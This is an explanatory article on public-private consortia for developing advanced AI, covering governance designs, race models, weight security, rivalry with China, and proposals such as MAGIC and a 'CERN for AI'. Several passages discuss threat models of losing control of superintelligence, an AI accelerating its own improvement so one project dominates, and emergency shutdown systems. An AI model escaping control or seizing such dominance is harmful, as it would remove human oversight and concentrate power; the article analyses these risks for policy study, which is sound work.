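# Public-private consortia for developing advanced AI and their risk of concentrating power

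## What a public-private AI consortium is

A public-private AI consortium is a lasting arrangement in which companies and one or more governments contribute resources such as money, chips, staff or security to shared AI work under agreed rules. The work can be as modest as a common set of safety tests or as ambitious as building the most advanced models in the world. Supporters think advanced AI is becoming too expensive and too dangerous for single companies to handle alone. They also worry about racing, in which developers cut safety work or caution to reach a capability before a rival. Critics fear that one well-supplied project with a government behind it would give a few people more power than anyone else could check. Both sides argue mostly about proposed designs, because there are few ambitious consortia to study. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Open Global Investment as a Governance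 Model for AGI* (2025) that, as of mid-2025, no national government or international organisation was publicly known to be running its own project at the leading edge of AI.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier for most of 2023 and is now far behind it.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, which in practice means large numbers of specialised chips. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and another increase of that size is possible by 2030. The data centre for such a training run would need tens of millions of top-end chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about the demand of a city of a million people.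 It would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which very few companies can pay, and much of the case for pooling resources starts from that cost.

The money buys a set of files containing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would have the model without paying for the data centre or the training. According to Belfield, no AI company in September 2024 had reached even the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, but keeping out a determined state is harder.

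AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A single AGI system could do the work of a tax lawyer, a chip designer and a novelist. Definitions vary. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research organisation Forethought counts only systems that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The definition matters because a treaty or contract may have terms that change once AGI exists, and somebody then has to decide whether it does. Forethought's draft treaty leaves that decision to an expert committee.

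Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system that made a century's worth of scientific progress in a few years would qualify.

Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people can make consequential decisions and fewer others can stop them. Secrecy alone can cause this. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the atomic bomb, and Bostrom recalls that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death. AI could concentrate power further. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI begins to speed up its own improvement, the first project to build AGI might determine what happens next for the whole world, and would itself choose whether to hand power back to others. Forethought calls the scenario speculative, and its likelihood depends on how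 fast and how concentrated the improvement is.

### How far a government can go

Governments can involve themselves in AI development to very different degrees. The table puts the usual steps in rough order.

| Step | Who owns the developer | Who decides what to train and release | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Private investors | The company, which can drop its promises | The company's customers; officials see what the company chooses to show |
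| Regulation | Private investors | The company, within limits the state enforces | Customers; regulators can demand reports and tests |
| Contracts | Private investors | The company, with the government setting terms as a buyer | Customers; the government gets what it pays for, sometimes first |
| Minority shareholding | Mostly private investors | Depends on the votes or vetoes that come with the shares | Usually unchanged |
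| Joint venture | Companies and government together | A shared board, under the venture's charter | The partners first, others on the partners' terms |
| Centralised project | Private, public or mixed | One leadership, with no domestic alternative | Whomever the project admits |
| Nationalisation | The state, or private owners under full state control | The state | Whomever the state admits |

Public control does not necessarily rise with public ownership. Bostrom points out that the US government typically owns no part of firms such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing, yet exerts more control over them than over most other private businesses. It is the main buyer of their weapons, issues the security clearances, posts its own staff inside their plants, and can use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*,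 suggests that a president might use the same Act to direct so much compute to a government project that nobody else could carry out a frontier training run. The country would then have a single AI project without any company changing ownership. Lawyers dispute whether this could work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

Regulation also varies in how much control it gives the state. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests, but it did not specify which tests to perform, and it was revoked in January 2025. Belfield describes stricter rules that could follow, under which a regulator would approve large training runs before they begin, audit data centres and decide whether a model may be sold. Even without owning any shares, a state with those powers would hold a large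 part of what lawyers call control rights, the legal and practical power to decide what to train, who may use it and when to stop.

Owning shares in a company does not necessarily bring control over it. In June 2026 President Trump said that the federal government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). A month later, Moon (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea of giving US sovereign funds a 5% stake in each of the leading companies. A stake without voting rights would give the public a share of the profits but no say over what a company trains. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, suggests small non-voting stakes in companies that benefit from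 public compute or contracts, as a way to repair public trust without putting officials in charge. A golden share, by contrast, is worth little as an investment but carries a veto over major decisions.

Nationalisation, at the far end of the table, is more hotly disputed. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes both public control and public ownership, and sees calls for them as recurring with every big technological revolution. The research group Convergence Analysis, in *Soft Nationalization*, expects neither side to get its way. It argues that Washington can meet its security needs by combining smaller steps, because owning frontier AI is different from controlling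 it. One reader of that essay replied that a government truly alarmed about superintelligence would overcome the legal and economic obstacles and end up with nationalisation or something indistinguishable from it. Who is right depends on how frightened officials become and how soon, which nobody can determine from the law.

A public-private consortium is normally set up either through contracts or as a joint venture. Under contracts, the companies stay separate and the agreements between them set out the common rules. A joint venture creates a new body with its own board, staff and property.

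### What the partners actually share

"Pooling AI development" can mean at least three commitments, which differ greatly in what a partner gives up.

Companies can share safety research, such as methods for testing a model or keeping it under human control. Each company keeps its own chips, weights and plans, and can leave without losing much. Sharing safety research still carries some risk. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, consider research into safer designs that get the same ability out of a smaller opaque model. They want such findings vetted before release, because anyone who applied the technique to the largest existing models could make them significantly more capable.

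Partners can also share infrastructure. They might use the same data centres, power supply and defences against spies while each trains and owns its own models. Someone must then allocate computing time, and a company that gets none cannot train. Whoever sets the schedule therefore has power over every partner, even without formal authority over anyone's research.

Joint training of a frontier model goes much further. It produces a single set of weights, so the partners must make a single decision about how the model should behave, when to release it and who may buy it. They also can't divide the model between them if they fall out. An argument for sharing safety research is therefore not an argument for joint training, though proposals often conflate the two by using words like "collaboration" for both.

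### Why outside rivals matter

A centralised project is one that does all frontier training in a country or alliance. A consortium that trains models jointly and has a government on its board is still not a centralised project if other companies keep building frontier models outside it.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains that those outsiders have the expertise to notice malpractice and a motive to expose it. They also compete for customers, so the public gets access to strong models sooner and more cheaply. And they keep AI and the state further apart, because a president has limited attention and can integrate closely with one project more easily than with five. A lone project could try to reproduce these effects through rules, such as letting many firms adapt and sell its models or accepting a ban on political lobbying. Forethought doubts that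 such rules would last, since they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and a powerful enough project could ignore them.

Forethought guesses that centralising Western AGI development would do more harm than good, but stresses that it is very unsure. That judgement is about a project with no Western rival, so it does not directly apply to a consortium with competitors. For such a consortium, the strength of the competitors matters, because a consortium that held most of a country's advanced chips would face little real competition even if rivals existed.

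A joint project can still have rivals. Bostrom examines the usual models, the Manhattan Project, the European physics laboratory CERN and the satellite consortium Intelsat, and finds that none of them would prevent competing projects by itself. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by setting up its own system, Intersputnik. To turn a consortium into a centralised project, a government must also act against competing projects, for example by banning frontier training without a licence, withholding chips or forcing a merger. The argument for doing so is that a project with no close competitor can pause to fix a safety problem. But centralising is a separate decision with its own drawbacks, and it is seldom clear from a proposal's name whether centralisation is part of the plan. Forethought's 2026 plan for an international project has members ban frontier training outside it. Belfield's allied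 partnership begins with a pilot and later absorbs the remaining projects. Both would end as centralised projects in the sense used here.

### Where the idea came from

The MAGIC paper, from October 2023, is an early and extreme version. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed that only one institution be allowed to develop advanced AI, with a global moratorium on everyone else. Governments would enforce it by requiring cloud companies to refuse any training run above a set size. They chose compute as the point of control because chips are physical, easy to detect and necessary for any model design. They left aside whether this was politically possible. Despite the word "consortium", the members would be states, and AI companies would mostly be subject to the rules.

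In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Those dates have not yet passed. "No startup can handle superintelligence," he wrote. He thought private companies could not keep Chinese spies from stealing their model weights, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something so powerful. He considered a joint venture between the big cloud providers, the AI companies and the government more likely than literal nationalisation. The companies would join "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner presents this chiefly as a forecast, but the same chapter also calls the project the only sane option. The two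 claims need separate support, because governments often don't choose the sane option.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) gave the idea official standing a few months later. According to its *2024 Executive Summary*, dated 19 November 2024, the Commission monitors the security implications of trade with China on behalf of Congress. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* called for Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The proposed measures are milder than that name suggests: multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX" rating from the secretary of defense, which would give the project's supplies national priority. Neither measure transfers ownership of a company or closes down a competitor. A news report of the time, *US government commission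 pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, adds that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies. The recommendation also leaves open whether one project or several would receive the contracts.

People who design or evaluate a consortium face a series of decisions that these early proposals mostly did not separate. The first is whether to pool anything, and if so, whether to pool safety research, infrastructure or training itself. Next come the legal form, the choice of members, and the terms on which rival companies and governments would contribute substantial resources and not withdraw later. Only after settling these can they see where power would concentrate and set the voting rights, access rules and outside oversight that might limit it. They can then compare the finished design with existing partnerships, such as the Genesis Mission Consortium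 in the United States.

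## Deciding whether to pool AI development

The main arguments for pooling are that a joint project would leave fewer rivals to race against, let its members share a cost that few companies can carry alone, and could improve security and put more people and compute into safety. A government strong enough to bring rival companies into one project could probably regulate them as rivals instead. The fair comparison is therefore with several competing projects under regulation, rather than with an unregulated race, which makes the case for pooling sound convincing.

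In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described what such regulation might involve. Every frontier company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. It would also have to publish nearly all the code and results of its safety research. Auditors with extensive access to the companies' systems would check how each company divided its compute. Later, independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the government would cap that risk.

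The United States is far from regulating AI strictly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories promise internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Strict regulation is therefore as hypothetical as a joint project. Both would need a capable government, so good versions of the two would probably occur together, as Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson warn in Forethought's comparison of one Western project with several.

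### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a race could make developers careless. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

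A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Enmity ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them the lead. Suppose the stronger team chooses a safety level of s. If the weaker team accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s, so accepting defeat is worth s × (1 − enmity). To overtake, the weaker team must cut its own safety to just below s − lead. Its AI then works with a probability of almost s − lead, and since it values its own success at 1, overtaking is worth that much too. The weaker team is indifferent between the two when

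s × (1 − enmity) = s − lead

Solving for s gives

s = lead / enmity

As long as the lead is smaller than the enmity, the leader's safety level s is lead / enmity, and the probability of disaster is 1 − s. Any more safety would let the weaker team overtake the leader, and any less would add risk without any benefit, because the leader is already winning. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result without writing out the algebra.

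Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and that two American companies are 0.1 apart. The leader's safety level is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80%. The companies then merge, which leaves a foreign team 0.4 behind as the nearest rival. Safety rises to 0.8 and the probability of disaster falls to 20%. But the foreign government reacts to the merger by putting far more money into its own team, which shrinks the lead to 0.2 and raises the probability of disaster to 60%. The risk is still lower than before the merger, but the reaction has reversed two-thirds of the reduction.

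| Situation | Lead | Enmity of the runner-up | Leader's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two domestic rivals | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Merger, foreign team well behind | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Foreign team speeds up | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Foreign team speeds up and dreads losing | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The last row drops the paper's assumption that all teams feel the same enmity. The derivation uses only the runner-up's enmity, because only the runner-up has to decide whether to overtake. A Chinese project might well dread an American victory more than one American company dreads another's. With an enmity of 1, the merger in this example achieves nothing once the foreign team has sped up.

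The paper's model also has no regulator, but one is easy to add. Suppose the two American companies stay separate and the law forbids either to go below a safety level of 0.7. The weaker company can no longer undercut the leader by much, so the leader can keep its level at 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 without losing. The probability of disaster is then 20%, the same as after the merger, and the country still has two companies. But the rule doesn't bind foreign teams. When the foreign team comes within 0.2 of the American leader, the leader cannot legally go below 0.7 to stay ahead, and the foreign team wins with a safety level of 0.5. The probability of disaster is then 50%, compared with 60% for the merged project, but the government has lost the race. It would probably drop the rule before letting that happen.

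These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on strong assumptions. They assume a race with a single finish line, where the first team to cross it takes everything. They also assume that each increase in safety slows development by the same amount, although in practice some precautions slow it very little and some make a product easier to sell. Finally, they assume that the merged project works at least as well as its best member did. If merging instead reduced capability by 0.2, the lead would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and the probability of disaster would be 60%, the same as if the foreign team had sped up.

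The danger also depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues find it lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, their formulas give a 50% probability of disaster when neither team knows either capability, 78% when each knows only its own and 67% when each knows both. In that example, rivals who already know their own capability would reduce the danger by revealing it to each other. At the maximum enmity, revealing it never helps. A loose consortium whose members keep competing but can see each other's progress could therefore reduce the danger or increase it, depending on how much they mind losing to each other.

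### Racing between domestic companies

In newer models, too, more competitors usually mean more danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that an industry split among more firms puts more of its resources into speed, and that above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm a firm even if it had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and try to win.

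That is an argument for mergers, but the same model also supports a consortium with competitors. According to UChicago Harris, a government-sponsored project that put safety before speed could encourage private companies to be more cautious too, without replacing them.

Gan's model allows a direct comparison of mergers and regulation. It covers the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, three labs racing at full speed get through that period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. The probability is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and treats it as the upper end of a range, so the differences between the cases are more informative than the probabilities themselves.

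Merging three labs into two cuts the risk by 22 percentage points. A rule that required every lab to devote the same share of its compute to capability research, and that could delay the end of the period by at most a year, would cut it slightly more, to 47%. Without that time limit, the best rule for the labs as a group would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

In this model, a complete merger does no better than a common rule that binds every lab. Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. With three labs the threshold is 8.3% a month, mostly because a lab that waits may lose the market to a rival. With one lab there are no rivals and no one else to bear part of the danger, so the threshold falls to the discount rate of 0.25% a month. The threshold is the same under a common rule. A merger and a common rule would therefore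 lead to the same pace of development, but the rule would leave the labs independent.

The rule has to be binding. If one of the three labs slowed to the ideal pace on its own, the other two would slow only partly and the risk would still be 57%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on whether companies' voluntary safety measures work in the long term, and notes that a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to less careful competitors. Pooling is much more attractive if the only alternative is a set of voluntary promises like the White House Accord.

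Rivals may sometimes restrain themselves without a merger or a law. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one possible pattern, the leading firm gets a certain distance ahead of safety, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, both pause unless they have already gone too far beyond what is safe. According to Gan's summary, a high risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing, a low risk sustains it, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder. The last finding seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information. This is probably because the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond.

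Competition can also make companies safer. Forethought points out that rivals have reasons to expose each other's malpractice, to publish safety research so as to look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A single project would lose those incentives, and its internal teams might still race each other. The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Gan leave out both rivals who expose each other's mistakes and customers who pay for safety, so they may overstate how much a merger would improve safety. Nobody has measured these effects, though, and Forethought does not know whether they would outweigh the pressure to cut corners.

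One reader of Forethought's essay objected that, even without racing, each additional AGI project is another chance to create a disastrous AI, and one such AI might be enough to ruin everything. If three projects each had an independent 10% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 27%. Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include this effect because only the winner can cause a disaster in it. Gan tried a version in which each additional lab adds its own danger, and the total risk rose with every lab from one to five.

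The objection is a good one, but it concerns the number of dangerous models, and a merged project could train many of them. If all the labs use similar methods, a flaw in one lab's models is likely to appear in the others', so three projects would not be much riskier than one. Regulation can also limit how many dangerous models are trained. Forethought suggests that several projects could be required to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable AI. This would be harder to enforce than a merger if companies could hide their training runs, but easier to reverse if it proved a mistake.

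### Racing with China

A merger's benefits depend heavily on foreign rivals, as the example above showed. In Forethought's analysis, the size of the American lead matters most. A large lead lets the United States slow down at the most dangerous moment, between human-level AI and superintelligence. Putting all Western compute into one project might therefore reduce racing, because the project would move faster and widen the lead. Its speed would probably increase by less than its compute. Gan, for example, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research at a given level of capability.

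Several things could cancel the gain. China might centralise too, and might be better at it. It might also try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A big project could become bureaucratic and less inventive. American leaders might find it politically harder to pause after selling the project to the public as a way to beat China. Forethought guesses that centralising would intensify the race overall, but says this could be wrong if China lacked the compute to respond or the American merger went surprisingly smoothly.

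Some readers thought that a merger would greatly slow American progress. One argued that the speed of an AI project depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, how to find faults and which ideas to pursue, and that a merged project would probably make these decisions less well than the best of several competitors. Another pointed to fusion power, where progress supposedly slowed drastically after funders backed a single reactor design. A third replied that fusion may have become centralised because it was hard. The Manhattan Project is a poor counterexample because hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb before it began, so there was nothing to merge. People who mainly fear losing control of AI would welcome slower progress, as long as the foreign rival didn't catch up. But supporters of pooling can't count on it to provide both a bigger lead and a slower pace.

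A bigger lead could also make competitors who are behind more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who had fallen behind in a simulated race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a rival that is far enough behind gives up. People playing a simple game may not behave like governments or AI companies, so the experiment can't settle the matter, but it casts doubt on the idea that a strong consortium would calm competitors outside it, at home or abroad.

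In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led China in AI capability by about four to eight months. It estimated that China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American development stopped. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered, so slowing American development would slow China's too. If that is right, the United States could regulate several competing companies strictly for up to a year without falling behind, and would not need to merge them first. An agreement with China could give the United States far more time, but merging American companies would not by itself produce one.

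Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think racing China is a mistake in the first place. They name three dangers. The first and most obvious is that the United States might lose. The second is war. Racing states might hand more nuclear decisions to machines, leaving less time to think in a crisis. They would also find it hard to judge who was ahead, because AI can't be counted like missiles. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might strike first. The third danger is that both countries might neglect safety and lose control of superintelligence, in which case it would hardly matter which of them had built it.

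They also doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not publicly talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States hasn't been consistent either, and has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of powerful chips to China. But China might feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting there is a race. A national project announced as a new Manhattan Project, as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission suggested in 2024, would be hard to explain to Beijing as a safety measure.

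Leopold Aschenbrenner, who published his forecast of a government project in the same year, had argued that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not respond while the United States built superintelligence, and that Washington would then care enough about safety to slow down. A lead makes caution possible but doesn't require it. A consortium's rules could require it, for instance by mandating a pause after certain test results, but the safety benefit would then come from the rules, and a government could impose the same rules on separate companies.

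This worry applies much less to sharing safety research. No country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share methods for controlling AI. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think such cooperation might succeed even if more ambitious agreements fail. Unlike a joint training project meant to beat China, a consortium limited to safety research could in principle include Chinese experts.

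### Protecting the models

Security is perhaps the most natural reason to involve a government. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that stopping a determined state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. The AI Futures Project also thinks American companies are far from secure against states. If the companies race ahead under those conditions, China could get superhuman AI soon after one of them builds it, and sooner than it would have without their work.

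A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and direct access to the government's best protection. But Forethought also sees disadvantages. One project that held the country's whole lead would be a more tempting target, and foreign states might attack it harder and before its defences were ready. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it would also have more staff and buildings to protect. And the government could give several companies the same help, or require them to meet a high standard at their own expense, which they might accept because so much money is at stake.

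Readers objected that a group of companies is only as secure as its weakest member, and that a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. This seems right when the companies' models are about equally good, since a thief then needs only one of them. If each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 41%. If compulsory standards halved each company's risk, the combined figure would be 23%. A single project would be safer than the regulated companies only if its own risk stayed below 23% even when spy services focused on it the efforts they had previously divided among five targets. That may well be possible with government protection, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies is in a good position to judge.

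Forethought concludes that a merger is more likely to stop weights from spreading to many different actors than to stop China from getting them. Weaker thieves would give up, but China has the resources to keep trying and more reason to do so. This suggests that a consortium should share guarded data centres but not training, which would give companies much of the government's help without ending competition. But a break-in at a shared site could expose several companies' models at once.

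### Spending more on safety

Competing companies duplicate much of each other's work. If five of them each spend $2 billion on similar models, a joint project could build one such model for $2 billion and have $8 billion left. Its leaders could spend the remainder on safety research, but the merger alone would not prevent them from spending the full $10 billion on a single model.

Whether pooling resources makes AI development safer depends partly on how many competitors remain. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical threshold. Below it, firms with more to spend can develop both safety and capability, and the outcome can be safer, according to UChicago Harris. Above it, extra resources raise the risk. Public money for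 a consortium is therefore a better idea in a country with few frontier companies than in one where a dozen others would keep racing outside it.

A government could let companies keep competing but order them to do more safety research. Gan tested a rule that raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its compute. The risk of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%, a smaller improvement than might be expected from five times the safety compute. The labs responded by racing harder, taking compute away from their customers and raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%.

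The AI Futures Project's proposal would block that response, because companies would also have to keep 70% of their compute for customers, leaving only 5% for capability research. In Gan's model, holding every lab to 5% cuts the risk to 40% even if no lab does additional safety research. The comparison is rough, since Gan did not model the whole proposal, but it suggests that extra safety spending works best when combined with a limit on speed. The same would be true in a joint project whose leaders wanted to reach AGI first.

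Enforcement is the harder part, because much safety research is also capability research and regulators would struggle to tell them apart. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish their safety research, so that a company that secretly used its safety budget to improve its models would also be funding its competitors' progress. A joint project has an advantage in principle, because the people who control the budget can see what their own staff are doing, but they may also be the ones in a hurry to advance capabilities.

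### Cost and the claim that one project is inevitable

The cost argument for pooling depends mostly on future costs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the cost of a frontier AI system in June 2025 at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and counted five to ten American firms able to produce one. A large technology company can afford that, but the far higher cost that Belfield projects for 2030 would probably leave fewer competitors.

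Several separate AI developers remained in late 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all signed the White House Accord as separate companies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains and industrial policy, looked at OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many different models. In July 2026, the largest provider on OpenRouter had 19% of usage and no other reached 16%. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of companies' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. The result for OpenRouter was about 1,150, roughly the same as for nine companies with equal shares.

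These figures come from a single platform, OpenRouter, where Chinese models that anyone can download accounted for about two-thirds of activity, so its users are probably not typical. Usage is also weak evidence of who could afford the next generation of models. But the study's count of frontier models supports the same conclusion. Of the 164 in its sample for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. No single developer came close to dominating, and rising costs had not yet forced anyone into a joint project.

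Forethought uses a simple calculation to dispute the view that governments might as well build a good AGI project now because economies of scale will eventually leave room for only one. Suppose that developing AGI costs $100 billion and selling its services brings in $250 billion. Two projects that split the market equally would each earn $125 billion and make a $25 billion profit. If a third joined, each would earn about $83 billion, which is less than the cost. In general, two projects can make a profit if total revenue is more than twice the cost of one, and three can if it is more than three times the cost.

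The rule's weakness is that competition lowers prices. If a second project drove total revenue down from $250 billion to $180 billion, each would earn $90 billion and lose money, and investors who foresaw this would not fund the second project. The projects may also be unequal, and the weaker one would then need an even larger market. So the rule shows that high costs don't have to end in a monopoly, but they still could.

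If one AI project would cost $100 billion, two would cost $200 billion, and a government might consider the second $100 billion a waste. Forethought replies that competition may produce enough innovation to be worth the money, and that antitrust law discourages monopolies anyway. Funding a second project would also preserve the outside scrutiny that a lone project lacks.

A single project might also emerge if a company's AI sped up its own research so much that nobody could catch up. Forethought takes this danger very seriously but thinks governments could prevent it with outside oversight, or by making the leader sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. They could also require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Governments would have to put these measures in place before the leader became powerful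 enough to refuse.

Governments might also take over AI development for national security reasons. Forethought expects the US government to be heavily involved whatever happens but, much like Convergence Analysis, thinks it could use milder means such as defence contracts. So a government that decides to pool some AI development still has to choose how much to pool and with whom.

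## Choosing the legal form and the members

The legal form of a consortium largely determines who can join it. States can set up an international organisation by treaty, one government can lead a partnership of allies and companies, or investors around the world can buy shares in a company. To compare the proposals, it is enough to know who pays, who owns the project, who decides, who may train frontier models, and who gets access to the results. The rule on training matters especially because it determines whether the consortium becomes a centralised project.

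### One project for the whole world

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that every country could join. Member states would pay for it and, since a treaty would create it, presumably own it jointly. MAGIC has the strictest training rule. Nobody else could train a model using more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations chips do during training). Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took 20 times as much, so the limit would have banned training a model that was already on sale.

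MAGIC would begin with models at about GPT-4's level and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. It would move on to stronger models only after succeeding, and would stop and wait for a breakthrough if it couldn't prove their safety. Members would at first receive scientific results, such as medical discoveries from narrow AI systems, because these cost almost nothing to share. Only vetted scientists would see the research itself, so many countries could take part in the ban while few people learned the secrets. These scientists would work in separate groups on computers with no internet connection, face prison for leaks, and promise not to join similar projects after leaving.

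Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rule for the members, which is a serious gap because MAGIC would have a great deal of power. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) adds an emergency shutdown system that would let world leaders halt training runs and withdraw models already in use. Regulators would hold regular drills to measure how long a shutdown takes. MAGIC, or a regulator it certified, would also supervise models somewhat below the limit. Whoever controlled MAGIC could therefore stop every frontier developer on Earth and would have no competitors.

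The most obvious objection is that the United States and China would have to close their own frontier projects in return for a share in one that neither controls. Bostrom thinks such an agreement is quite remote at present. To reach one, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and a few other countries that host most advanced development each impose a national moratorium, and that a treaty later join these together. They point to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. But industry had a safer substitute for those chemicals, whereas MAGIC would have to invent safer AI after the ban began.

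MAGIC would also have to keep lowering the limit, because developers can get the same ability from less compute as algorithms improve. Each reduction would bring more ordinary companies and universities under the ban, and they would be harder to monitor than a handful of giant data centres.

### Shared laboratories

CERN is a much less restrictive model. Its member states pooled money and expertise to build particle accelerators, and Chatham House notes that it has concentrated on fundamental science rather than technical standards. People now use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different things. Miotti and Wasil apply it to MAGIC, which would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, although CERN has never had exclusive rights to physics research.

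*Building CERN for AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a version closer to the original. The institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The European Union, member countries and private companies would pay most of this, with some income from licences and from renting out compute. It would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of public body set up under EU law to run joint research programmes. Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives, and two boards of independent experts would check its mission and its decisions about scaling and deployment. The first members would be European states and trusted partners such as Canada. Outside researchers and companies would work with the institution on open projects, while in-house teams would handle sensitive ones. Everyone else could still train frontier models.

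Critics can fairly say that this is too little money. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, more than twice the institution's three-year budget. The Centre for Future Generations replies that the Chinese company DeepSeek succeeded with relatively few resources, and that research into reliability could matter as much as scale. It does not expect the institution to reach the frontier immediately. The budget dates from a 2024 report by the think tank, then called the International Center for Future Generations, which said the money would ensure access to competitive computing infrastructure. The money might pay for one leading data centre and a few training runs, which would leave little room for a failed attempt.

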